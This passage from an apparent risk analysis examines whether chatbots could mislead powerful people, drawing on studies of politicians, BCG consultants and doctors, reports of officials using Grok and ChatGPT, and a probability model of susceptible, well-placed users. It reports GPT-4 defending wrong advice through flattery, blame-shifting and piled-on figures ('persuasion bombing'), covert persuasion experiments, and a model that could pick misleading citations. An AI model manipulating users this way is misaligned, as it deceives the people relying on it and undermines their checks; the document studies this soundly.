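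The researchers interpret the loan result as the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of money already spent on it. In their scenario, the government had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and had recovered either $450 million or $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million, and forecast that the government would recover both this and the rest of the original $500 million.

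A vote to extend may be reasonable, because anyone who believed the forecast would expect to get back more than the extra $100 million. People were also no keener to continue after a larger loss, which is some evidence that sunk costs weren't driving their answers. Among politicians, 86% voted to extend after the smaller loss and 81% after the larger one. Politicians may have been more willing than citizens to believe the department, even though its previous forecast had been wrong. That would be no more reassuring, since Shan Hanes emptied his bank because he believed that one more payment would recover the rest.

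The supporting materials also show that about 30% of the politicians contradicted themselves on the community centre, compared with half of the citizens, and the researchers set these people's answers aside. Politicians may reason more consistently, or they may have paid more attention because an interviewer had handed them the tablet.

Researchers still disagree about how much politicians' decisions differ from other people's. *In a League of Their Own*, a study of politicians' judgement, contrasts Sheffer's results with an older experiment by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz that found mostly differences.

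Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, reported five experiments with about 300 American state legislators, 900 local policymakers and 1,800 members of the public. When asked in general terms, politicians were more committed than the public to the rights of political minorities. Three of the experiments presented specific policies that would weaken the losing party, and varied only whether the participant's own party was in the majority. In those experiments, politicians were about as willing as the public to put their party's advantage first.

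The choices were hypothetical, and nobody was trying to persuade the participants. But the results suggest that officeholders' stated principles are weak evidence of what they would do if someone presented a harmful act as a victory for their side.

### Lobbyists, staff and AI systems

Politicians seem to have learned to be careful with lobbyists. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two American state legislatures, in which three real lobbyists gave policy information to randomly chosen legislators. There was no evidence that the information changed the positions the legislators took in public. The same information had an effect when a member of the legislature's own staff provided it.

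This is some of the best evidence for the reassuring view because it comes from real decisions instead of a questionnaire. But while the legislators were wary of people they knew had an interest in the outcome, they were much less wary of their own staff, so a manipulator who persuaded an aide could reach the legislator through a trusted source. It is unknown whether a legislator would treat a chatbot more like a lobbyist or more like an aide.

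No published experiment seems to have tested AI persuasion on both officials and the public. The large experiments on AI persuasion have used ordinary adults. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with champion debaters as persuaders, not as targets of persuasion. The closest experiments on people with professional standing used business consultants.

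In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people an AI assistant that subtly promoted a position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, during ordinary use for eight weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,406 people, the AI argued openly against some people's existing view in a single conversation and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. The open argument moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

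If officials respond similarly, those who use a chatbot only for routine work are unlikely to absorb its political slant. But the result is an average, and a small average effect can mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot.

### Why averages cannot reveal the most susceptible

Suppose a chatbot's argument moves almost everyone by 5 points on a 100-point scale, but moves a few people, the extreme responders, by 60. Among the public, ten people in every 10,000 are extreme responders. We treat extreme responders as the susceptible people and politicians as the well-placed ones. The proportion of extreme responders among politicians might be a tenth as large as among the public (*r* = 0.1), the same (*r* = 1) or ten times as large (*r* = 10).

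| *r* | Extreme responders per 10,000 politicians | Politicians' average movement | Expected extreme responders among 190 politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.01 points | 0.02 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.06 points | 0.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.55 points | 1.9 |

The last column assumes an experiment with 380 politicians, about as many as answered Sheffer's loan question. Half of the 380 hear the argument. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible on such a scale, the margin of error on the average movement is about 5 points either way. The averages in the table differ by about half a point at most, so the experiment could not show whether *r* is 0.1 or 10.

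With an *r* of 0.1, politicians would have the same average as the public if those who weren't extreme responders moved by 5.05 points instead of 5. A lower average would not show that politicians had fewer extreme responders. If most politicians moved by only 3 points but 100 in every 10,000 were extreme responders, their average would be 3.57 points. They would look more resistant than the public, but have ten times the share of people whose views the chatbot could completely reverse.

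In most paired experiments, researchers cannot identify individual extreme responders, because each person sees only one version of the question and nobody knows how they would have answered the other. Asking for opinions before and after the argument would help, but to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, about 3,000 politicians would still have to hear the argument without a single extreme response. Bram's five experiments together had about 1,200 politicians.

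Even a sample of 3,000 would test only one argument, on people who agreed to take part, in whatever state they were in that day. In Sheffer's second round of interviews, 46 of the 308 members of Canada's House of Commons took part. A member who was manic, newly bereaved or absorbed in a secret correspondence would probably not have taken part.

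## Consultants who tried to check a language model's advice

Powerful people are more likely to ask an AI system for help with their work than to debate politics with it. If its answer is wrong, they may make a harmful decision while trying to do their job well. In 2023, researchers tested this on staff at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that hires about 1% of applicants.

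### A problem designed to mislead

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 BCG consultants and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. About half the consultants developed and marketed an imaginary shoe, and GPT-4 helped them do this faster and better. The other 373 worked on a problem that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

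The problem was about an invented clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion, and GPT-4 tended to miss them.

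The consultants first solved a similar problem without AI. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 and half an hour of training in using it. According to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the training included an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly and a warning not to rely on it heavily for this kind of problem. Results counted towards the consultants' bonuses, so they had good reason to try.

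| | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the written recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

By these figures, GPT-4 misled at least 16% of the untrained consultants who would have been right on their own, and at least 29% of the trained ones. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 also helped some people who would otherwise have been wrong. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but there is no sign that the warning helped. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident.

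Whether GPT-4 persuaded these people is less clear. Many participants told the researchers informally that they had found its reasoning very convincing. But the consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner, and some may have copied its answer to save effort, which would not necessarily mean they were easy to persuade.

### Wrong answers that read well

The coherence scores suggest that checks may not catch such mistakes. BCG consultants from outside the experiment and business students graded the recommendations without knowing the right answer. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without it averaged 6. A manager who read the recommendations without redoing the analysis might well have preferred the wrong ones.

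A second reviewer also helps less if both people use the same model. Suppose two consultants solve the problem separately and their errors are unrelated. Without GPT-4, both would be wrong 2.4% of the time (0.155 × 0.155). At the error rate of the GPT-4 group that received training, both would be wrong 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The real figure would probably be higher than 16%, because the model would tend to lead both to the same mistake.

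The consultants had little power because they were junior staff, and in real life a client would decide where to invest. But their clients include people with far more power, and a mistaken consultant could mislead a client who never uses a chatbot, just as an aide could mislead a legislator.

### What GPT-4 did when consultants objected

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues later studied the consultants who had questioned GPT-4's advice on this problem. They described the results in a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, and in *Validating LLM Output?*, a February 2026 article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 consultants tried to check the model's output and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

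Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, the combined size of the two GPT-4 groups. If the 72 who challenged the model are among them, about 70% never did, though some of those may have checked the figures themselves.

The 72 checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright. GPT-4 usually defended its original recommendation. At first it added more statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, and after further challenges it combined a wider range of tactics. The researchers read the conversations and sorted the tactics into the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's theory of rhetoric:

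- **Credibility (ethos).** GPT-4 displayed its calculations, apologised for errors while treating them as minor, or shifted the blame. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and added, "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- **Logic (logos).** It produced comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported its first answer, often without the consultant having asked for them.
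- **Emotion (pathos).** It praised the consultant's judgment, copied their language and wrote of "we", as if the two were partners.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Here the false idea came from the model, which kept arguing for it against a sceptical user, whereas in the worst recorded chatbot cases the false idea usually came from the user and the chatbot agreed with it. Anyone trying to steer an official towards a particular decision would need a model that introduces an idea and keeps arguing for it when the official is sceptical.

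### What the transcripts leave open

Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their recommendation because of these replies. Randazzo says that users end up persuaded or worn down, but testing this would require a comparison group, such as consultants whose model repeated its answer without further argument, and Walsh doesn't describe one. Comparing the 72 with the other GPT-4 users wouldn't be a reliable test either, because people who question an answer may be more skilled or may already suspect that it is wrong.

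It would also help to know how GPT-4 responds when someone challenges a correct answer. A good analyst also responds to a challenge by producing more data and explaining the reasoning again. If GPT-4 responds in the same way whether its answer is right or wrong, its replies show that it is poor at recognising its mistakes, but not that it uses persuasion to protect them.

The persuasion also had no known goal. Nobody had told GPT-4 to favour a brand, whereas Google DeepMind's researchers gave their model covert instructions to push one side. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers who studied the consultants, argues that the logic of systems like GPT-4 is designed for "adoption and stickiness". Transcripts of GPT-4's replies cannot confirm this, because it is a claim about how OpenAI built the model.

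Downes (2026), a critic of the study, doubts that the business problem has a single correct answer. However, 84.5% of the consultants who worked alone chose the answer the researchers had in mind, which is some evidence that it does. His other objections are stronger. He points out that a model asked to "validate" its answer will defend it, as people do when asked the same thing, and that GPT-4 dates from 2023.

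Current models are far more capable and might well solve this problem on the first attempt, which would make following their advice safer on average. But people who have seen a model be right many times have more reason to trust it, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Doctors given wrong advice by newer systems

Experiments on doctors measure the effect on people's decisions more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o, a later model than the one used at BCG. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

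Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

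In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from an AI system built on Llama-4 Scout and the passages from medical texts that it cited as evidence. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

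In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%). When they thought none of the passages supported the AI, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control how convincing the passages were. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Still, the result suggests that professionals look for evidence rather than defer to AI blindly, and that evidence can mislead them if it looks relevant. A deceptive model could choose its citations to mislead them in this way.

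In other studies, professionals resisted AI, although not always to their benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many doctors must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes from consultations that used a chatbot were almost indistinguishable from other notes. This shows that the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but because nobody planted errors in the trial, it does not show that they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

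### Does expertise protect people?

The clearest evidence that experience offers some protection comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, much as early fake profits had built Shan Hanes's trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of scans accurately when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

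*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, likewise finds that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often. At BCG, the consultants who had done best on the first problem still did 17% worse with GPT-4, although the effect was generally larger for weaker performers. Consultants with less time at the firm were about 12 percentage points less likely to be right, but this figure includes those who worked without GPT-4, so it does not show that experience reduced GPT-4's effect.

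For mistakes of this kind, the overlap ratio *r* may therefore be below 1 among people whose power comes from expertise, such as senior surgeons or weapons engineers, when they work in their own field. The evidence is less comforting about ministers and chief executives, who make decisions on dozens of subjects and are not specialists in most of them.

### From a wrong analysis to a grave act

The participants in these experiments wanted the right answer, the advice looked helpful, and following it broke no rule. None of them were asked to do something they knew to be wrong. The doctors worked on written cases, so no patient could be harmed. Being misled in these conditions does not make someone susceptible in the sense used here, because many capable people were misled.

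Someone asked to leak secrets or release a pathogen has reasons to refuse that the consultants, like most fraud victims, did not have. Their error rate of 30% to 40% is therefore almost no guide to how many people would commit a grave act. The experiments also took place in single sessions, some as short as 20 minutes, so they cannot show whether someone who accepts a model's analysis every day for a year becomes easier to lead into something worse.

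The consultants are much better evidence about grave harm that looks like ordinary work. An intelligence analyst might accept a false account of who launched a missile, or a laboratory manager might accept a faulty calculation showing that a dangerous sample is safe to move. Like the employees who pay a fraudster posing as their boss, these people would believe they were doing their jobs, so vetting would be of little use.

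Checks would still help if someone examined the original evidence instead of the model's account of it. Randazzo and colleagues recommend verifying a model's claims outside the conversation, much as Hanes's neighbour told him to collect the money in person. The effect of such mistakes in government would depend on which decisions officials and their staff ask a chatbot about.

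## How heads of government, legislators and their staff use chatbots

A prime minister, a general and reportedly a president have consulted chatbots about their work. This weakens the claim that powerful people have little exposure to chatbots, which assumes that they are too busy for long conversations with one and have human experts to ask instead. The danger depends on how much they rely on the answers and on who can stop them from acting on a bad one.

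### The president and Grok

On 28 October 2026, Democratic members of Congress Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked President Trump in a letter whether he had been taking advice from Grok on his official duties. The letter, published by House Judiciary Democrats (2026), relies on press reports about an Oval Office meeting the previous December.

The reports of President Trump using Grok come from a TIME magazine profile, *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. During a "clandestine" meeting with Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, Trump spent hours asking the chatbot about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans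 would probably celebrate his downfall. American forces seized Maduro the following month, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

This is weak evidence that Grok influenced the decision. The account of Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official, and later coverage, such as Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026), repeats the TIME report without adding another witness. Raskin and Garcia cite a TechCrunch headline that says Grok "encouraged" Trump to capture Maduro, but in the passage from TIME, Grok only predicted how the public would respond. Trump brought up the capture himself, and he was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

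A prediction can still affect a decision, because a leader who fears a backlash has less reason to hesitate if he hears that people will celebrate. A correct prediction also makes the next one more persuasive, although this one was fairly easy to make, since crowds often celebrate when an unpopular ruler falls.

The White House did not immediately respond to AFP, but an official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, which neither confirms nor denies that the conversation took place. Raskin and Garcia had asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they wanted it to cover topics including contracts with AI companies, security safeguards and any past incidents that had raised concerns. Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's questions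 and the chatbot's answers are presidential records, which belong to the public. If they are right, historians may eventually be able to read the conversation.

### Was anyone steering?

Officials can use chatbots without being manipulated by them. None of the reports about officials described here shows a model steering an official towards the model's own goals.

Raskin and Garcia worry more about the people who build chatbots. They recall that in July 2025, after Musk had Grok changed to make it less "politically correct", it called itself "MechaHitler" and praised Hitler. The episode shows that an owner can change a chatbot's political answers for all its users at once, whether or not the owner intends the exact result. People noticed that change because it was so crude, but they might not notice a slight bias in answers about one country for a long time.

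The letter also mentions Musk's business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. But those interests would, if anything, have given him a reason to want Grok to discourage the capture. Musk was at the meeting and could have argued in person for whatever he wanted, so even a full transcript might not separate his influence from Grok's.

Confidentiality is a separate problem. If someone asks a chatbot how a country would react to the capture of its president, a company or an intruder with access to the conversation could learn that he is considering it, even if the answer doesn't influence him.

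### What officials have said about their own use

Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he used AI services quite often, if only for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not enter security-sensitive information. Asking for the opposite view is a sensible precaution against a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, provided he also does so when he is sure he is right.

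In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He was presumably joking about the closeness, but he also said he was using AI to help him make better decisions as a commander. He gave no example of a chatbot changing an order.

Peter Kyle's use of ChatGPT is more directly documented. In March 2025, when he was the British technology secretary, New Scientist published some of his questions to the chatbot, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. A minister might ask a junior aide the same questions, and a poor answer to either would do little harm.

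These accounts are better evidence of use than an anonymous leak, but they probably make that use look safer than it is. A politician has reason to mention asking a chatbot for a second opinion, and to keep quiet about discussing with it whether his colleagues are plotting against him. Leaks have the opposite bias, because people are unlikely to tell a journalist about routine uses such as shortening a speech.

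There are few good figures on how many ministers and legislators use chatbots, but there is more information about civil servants. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants had access to Microsoft's Copilot for three months, and they reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Much of the work was routine, such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. The figure shows how quickly AI can become part of the paperwork that ministers depend on, but it doesn't measure how often AI affects decisions.

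Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the Pentagon's head of AI said in June 2026 that the military had used the chatbot Grok in the war with Iran, including for strikes on targets. This statement is about the institution's use of Grok, so we can't tell from it how much any individual officer trusts the chatbot.

### Three routes into a decision

A chatbot's answer can reach a powerful person in at least three ways, and the people who could notice a mistake differ in each case.

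| Route | Who knows that AI was involved | Who could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The official asks a chatbot alone | Often only the official | Advisers, if the official tells them about the idea |
| Staff use a chatbot to draft what the official reads | The staff member, and perhaps some colleagues | The staff member, or an official who questions the draft |
| AI text enters an official document unchecked | Perhaps only the person who produced it | A reader who goes back to the original evidence |

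Officials who ask a chatbot themselves know that the answer came from a machine. Those who read a briefing may not know that an aide used a chatbot to prepare it, and may believe the chatbot's mistakes because they trust the aide, much as legislators trusted their own staff more than lobbyists.

A leader too busy to use a chatbot may have more indirect exposure than one with more time, because busy people depend more on what others write for them. The overlap ratio *r* does not capture this indirect exposure. An aide who drafts a minister's briefings may have no authority, and so fall below any threshold for being well-placed, but still influence what the minister does.

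Departments that use the same model may share its mistakes. According to Wilkinson, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services are among the federal bodies using Grok to varying degrees, although it has been slow to catch on with workers elsewhere.

Record-keeping rules make such influence hard to trace. The National Archives tells American agencies to keep a record of AI use when they rely on it for a decision or for official business, but Wilkinson explains that each agency decides which uses meet that standard. An aide may regard a quick question to a chatbot as a personal convenience even if the answer shapes a memo.

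### The false report about a Chinese ship

The third route nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN's sources said.

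An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

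One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways. CNN based its account on four people familiar with the episode and could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The analyst, like the consultants whom GPT-4 misled, was trying to do the job and does not seem to have been unusually susceptible. Whoever ordered the interception may never have used a chatbot. Vetting and low personal exposure to chatbots would have made no difference, and the operation stopped only because someone checked the evidence rather than relying on the report.

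That supports the reassuring view, because the check worked before anyone boarded the ship. But it came very late, and it may have depended on how serious the accusation was. A false report that only moved a vessel up a watch list would probably attract less scrutiny. Schuler adds that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, and different organisations follow different safety procedures.

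*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. Nobody knows how many such errors go unnoticed. Readers can expose an invented study relatively easily by searching for it and finding nothing, but few can check a claim that comes from classified intercepts.

Raskin and Garcia also cite a Bloomberg report that "overreliance" on AI contributed to an American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children. If that is correct, the checks failed, unlike in the ship case, and the harm was far worse. But AFP treats the claim as an allegation, and relying too heavily on a targeting system is different from being persuaded by a chatbot.

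### How intense is the use?

Severe cases of harm from chatbots typically involve long, private and emotional conversations. None of the accounts above describes an official confiding in a chatbot for weeks, losing sleep over it or coming to believe that it was conscious.

Trump's reported session with Grok most resembles a delusional spiral, because it lasted hours and concerned his legacy, an emotional topic that invites flattery. But other people were present, and the session was still short compared with the worst cases. Even 200 messages that day would be about 1% of the average chat log that Moore and colleagues studied. In the other accounts, people asked chatbots for second opinions, help with decisions and answers to factual questions. That looks much more like the routine use that barely shifted political views over eight weeks than like a delusional spiral.

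The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the low-exposure claim. Senior people use chatbots for work, but no public evidence shows them using chatbots in the way that typically precedes severe harm.

This absence is only modestly reassuring, because intense use would be the hardest kind to discover. The Presidential Records Act covers official duties, so it would probably not cover questions about his marriage that a president typed to a chatbot on a personal phone. Freedom of information requests have similar limits. Aides might notice that a minister was tired or distracted without learning why.

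Intense use over many weeks is not always necessary either, as the cases of the Californian medical professional and the consultants showed. Officials are often short of sleep and time during a crisis, when their decisions matter most.

### Powers that one person can use alone

Even if a chatbot changes a leader's mind, advisers, a cabinet and a legislature can often restrain what the leader does. How much protection they offer depends on the country and the decision. Sweden's constitution requires the government to make its decisions collectively, with at least five ministers taking part. A prime minister there who got a reckless idea from a chatbot would have to persuade colleagues who had not been in the conversation, and parliament could remove him if he lost its confidence.

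An American president can do more alone, including pardoning people convicted of federal crimes, declassifying secrets and dismissing many senior officials. Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but Raskin and Garcia complain that Trump ordered the attack on Venezuela without its authorisation. Planning such an operation still gives generals and lawyers time to object, but most of them work for the president, and a dominant boss can weaken checks that depend on subordinates.

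The starkest example is a nuclear strike, which the president can order without the approval of Congress, the cabinet or the defence secretary. Officers must refuse an order they know to be illegal, but they might have only minutes to decide if the president believed that enemy missiles were on their way. A false warning in a trusted intelligence report might be enough to make the president order a strike by mistake, even if the president was neither deluded nor fond of a chatbot.

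## How the overlap changes the estimate of risk

Very few people can order a nuclear strike, but more could ruin a bank or take a pathogen out of a laboratory. Whether any of them is susceptible at a given moment depends on how many people use chatbots, how common susceptibility is, how rare such power is, and how strongly the two traits exclude each other. The overlap ratio *r* expresses that exclusion, but none of the seven bodies of evidence measures *r* for people who could cause a catastrophe.

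### The seven cases side by side

| Evidence | Claim it tests | Which way it points | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed by chatbots | Low leverage | Slightly reassuring: those described were mostly young or in ordinary jobs | Weak, because few records include occupation |
| Fraud surveys | Low leverage | Mixed: *r* runs from 0.6 to 1.9, depending on the fraud | Moderate for income and education, very weak for great power |
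| Shan Hanes's bank | Checks | Worrying: staff went along with the boss | Strong proof that it can happen, no evidence of how often |
| David Slater and other espionage cases | Vetting | Mixed: vetting missed Slater, but known betrayals are very rare | Moderate, because nobody knows how many spies go uncaught |
| Experiments on politicians | Low leverage | Slightly worrying: politicians make many of the same mistakes as citizens | Moderate for averages, almost none for the most susceptible |
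| Consultants and doctors | Low leverage and checks | Worrying, though experience gives some protection | Strong for honest mistakes, weak for grave acts |
| Officials' use of chatbots | Low exposure and checks | Mixed: leaders use chatbots, but no public case looks like a delusional spiral | Weak, because it rests on leaks and officials' own accounts |

The rows can't simply be tallied, because they concern different positions. Vetting that works for intelligence staff, for example, does nothing about a bank chief whose employees obey him. The fraud surveys come closest to measuring *r*, but they use thresholds, such as a college degree, that a large part of the population meets. Extending their results to the people who matter most requires assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on which ones are chosen.

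### Counting the people who are both

Start with *N* users, of whom a share *P(S)* is susceptible. If susceptibility had nothing to do with power, a share *P(L)* of those susceptible users would be well-placed. Multiplying by *r* corrects for any relationship between the two:

expected number of susceptible, well-placed users = *N* × *P(S)* × *P(L)* × *r*

The ratio is the same in both directions, so at an *r* of 0.1, well-placed people are also a tenth as likely as people in general to be susceptible.

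If *P(S)* is 0.07%, the share of weekly users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania, a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users has 840,000 such users. If the threshold for leverage is set so that one person in 100,000 passes it, 12,000 of the chatbot's users do. The expected number of users with both traits is then 8.4 if *r* is 1, 0.84 if *r* is 0.1, and 0.084 if *r* is 0.01.

An expected number of 0.84 is an average over many imaginary weeks, some with no such person and some with two or three. If one user's state has no effect on another's, the chance of at least one such person is 1 − e^(−expected number), where e is about 2.718. For the three values of *r*, this chance is 99.98%, 57% and 8%.

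The next table repeats the calculation for a much lower and a much higher threshold. Each cell has the expected number of people, followed by the chance of at least one.

| Share who are well-placed | Well-placed users | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 840 (over 99.99%) | 84 (over 99.99%) | 8.4 (99.98%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 | 8.4 (99.98%) | 0.84 (57%) | 0.084 (8%) |
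| 1 in 10 million | 120 | 0.084 (8%) | 0.0084 (0.8%) | 0.00084 (0.08%) |

At 1 in 1,000, *r* hardly matters, because even an *r* of 0.01 leaves about eight people. At 1 in 10 million, there is most likely nobody in a given week, whatever *r* is. The value of *r* matters much only in the middle row, where it determines whether such a person almost certainly exists or probably does not.

That holds if the question is whether anyone with both traits exists. The bottom row also matters to a developer who wants to keep the probability of catastrophe below 0.1%, the example Clymer and colleagues give. In that row, before counting exposure and checks, the chance is below 0.1% only when *r* is 0.01.

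The calculation also treats users as independent cases. If an update made a chatbot much more flattering, it might unsettle many people in the same week. For the same average number of people unsettled per week, there would be more weeks with none and a few weeks with many.

### What the 0.07% stands for

The 0.07% figure measures signs of psychosis, which are only a stand-in for obedience to a persuader. Someone with a fixed delusion may be harder to steer than a healthy person, since a manipulator would have to find a plan that fits the delusion. But the figure would leave out people like Hanes and Slater if they showed no signs of illness. Sharma and colleagues found markers of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. That is nearly five times 0.07%, although it is a share of conversations rather than people.

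An error in *P(S)* changes the estimate as much as an error of the same size in *r*. Suppose that only one in 100 of the people with signs of psychosis or mania would do something grave because a chatbot urged it. The expected number then falls from 8.4 to 0.084, just as it would if *r* were 0.01. Arguing only about *r* leaves out *P(S)*, which is at least as uncertain.

The two numbers also have to describe the same kind of susceptibility. Psychosis makes it hard to run anything, so *r* for psychosis is probably well below 1. For investment fraud, *r* seems to be near 1 after accounting for who receives the offers. Combining the rate of one with the *r* of the other would not give a valid estimate for either.

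Improving how a model behaves can also lower the risk, even if *r* stays the same. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards in difficult mental health conversations. Such improvements don't help if the persuader is a criminal using another model.

### How a small correlation changes *r*

Suppose that everyone has one score for susceptibility and another for leverage. Suppose too that the scores follow a joint normal distribution. Each set of scores then forms a bell curve, and a single number, the correlation, describes the whole relationship between them. Susceptible people are the top 0.07% on one score, and well-placed people are the top 1 in 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million on the other. These assumptions fix *r* for any correlation:

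| Correlation | *r* at 1 in 1,000 | *r* at 1 in 100,000 | *r* at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| −0.2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

A correlation of −0.1, at which one trait accounts for only 1% of the variation in the other, removes more than four-fifths of the overlap between the top 1 in 100,000 on each trait. A correlation of −0.2 removes nearly all of it.

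Even a weak negative correlation between susceptibility and leverage greatly reduces the overlap, because both groups are at the extremes of their distributions. People in the top 0.07% for susceptibility average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of −0.1, their average leverage score is about 0.35 standard deviations below everyone else's, a difference few people would notice in daily life. Being well-placed at 1 in 100,000 takes a leverage score about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. The distribution falls so steeply there that lowering the average by 0.35 standard deviations leaves only about a fifth as many people above that score.

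This supports the reassuring view if the correlation is negative and the bell-curve assumption holds, but both are hard to establish. In a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.06 either way. A researcher who found a correlation of −0.1 could therefore only narrow *r* at 1 in 100,000 to between about 0.05 and about 0.5.

Extrapolating from fraud data with the bell curve can turn a modest result into an extreme one. In the survey by Fontes and colleagues, *r* was about 0.7 for people earning $100,000 or more. If a third of adults earn that much, a correlation of about −0.17 would explain this. The same correlation gives an *r* of about 0.04 at 1 in 100,000. For investment fraud, where graduates were over-represented among the victims, the same method would put *r* far above 1. Nobody has the data to test either extrapolation on people with real power.

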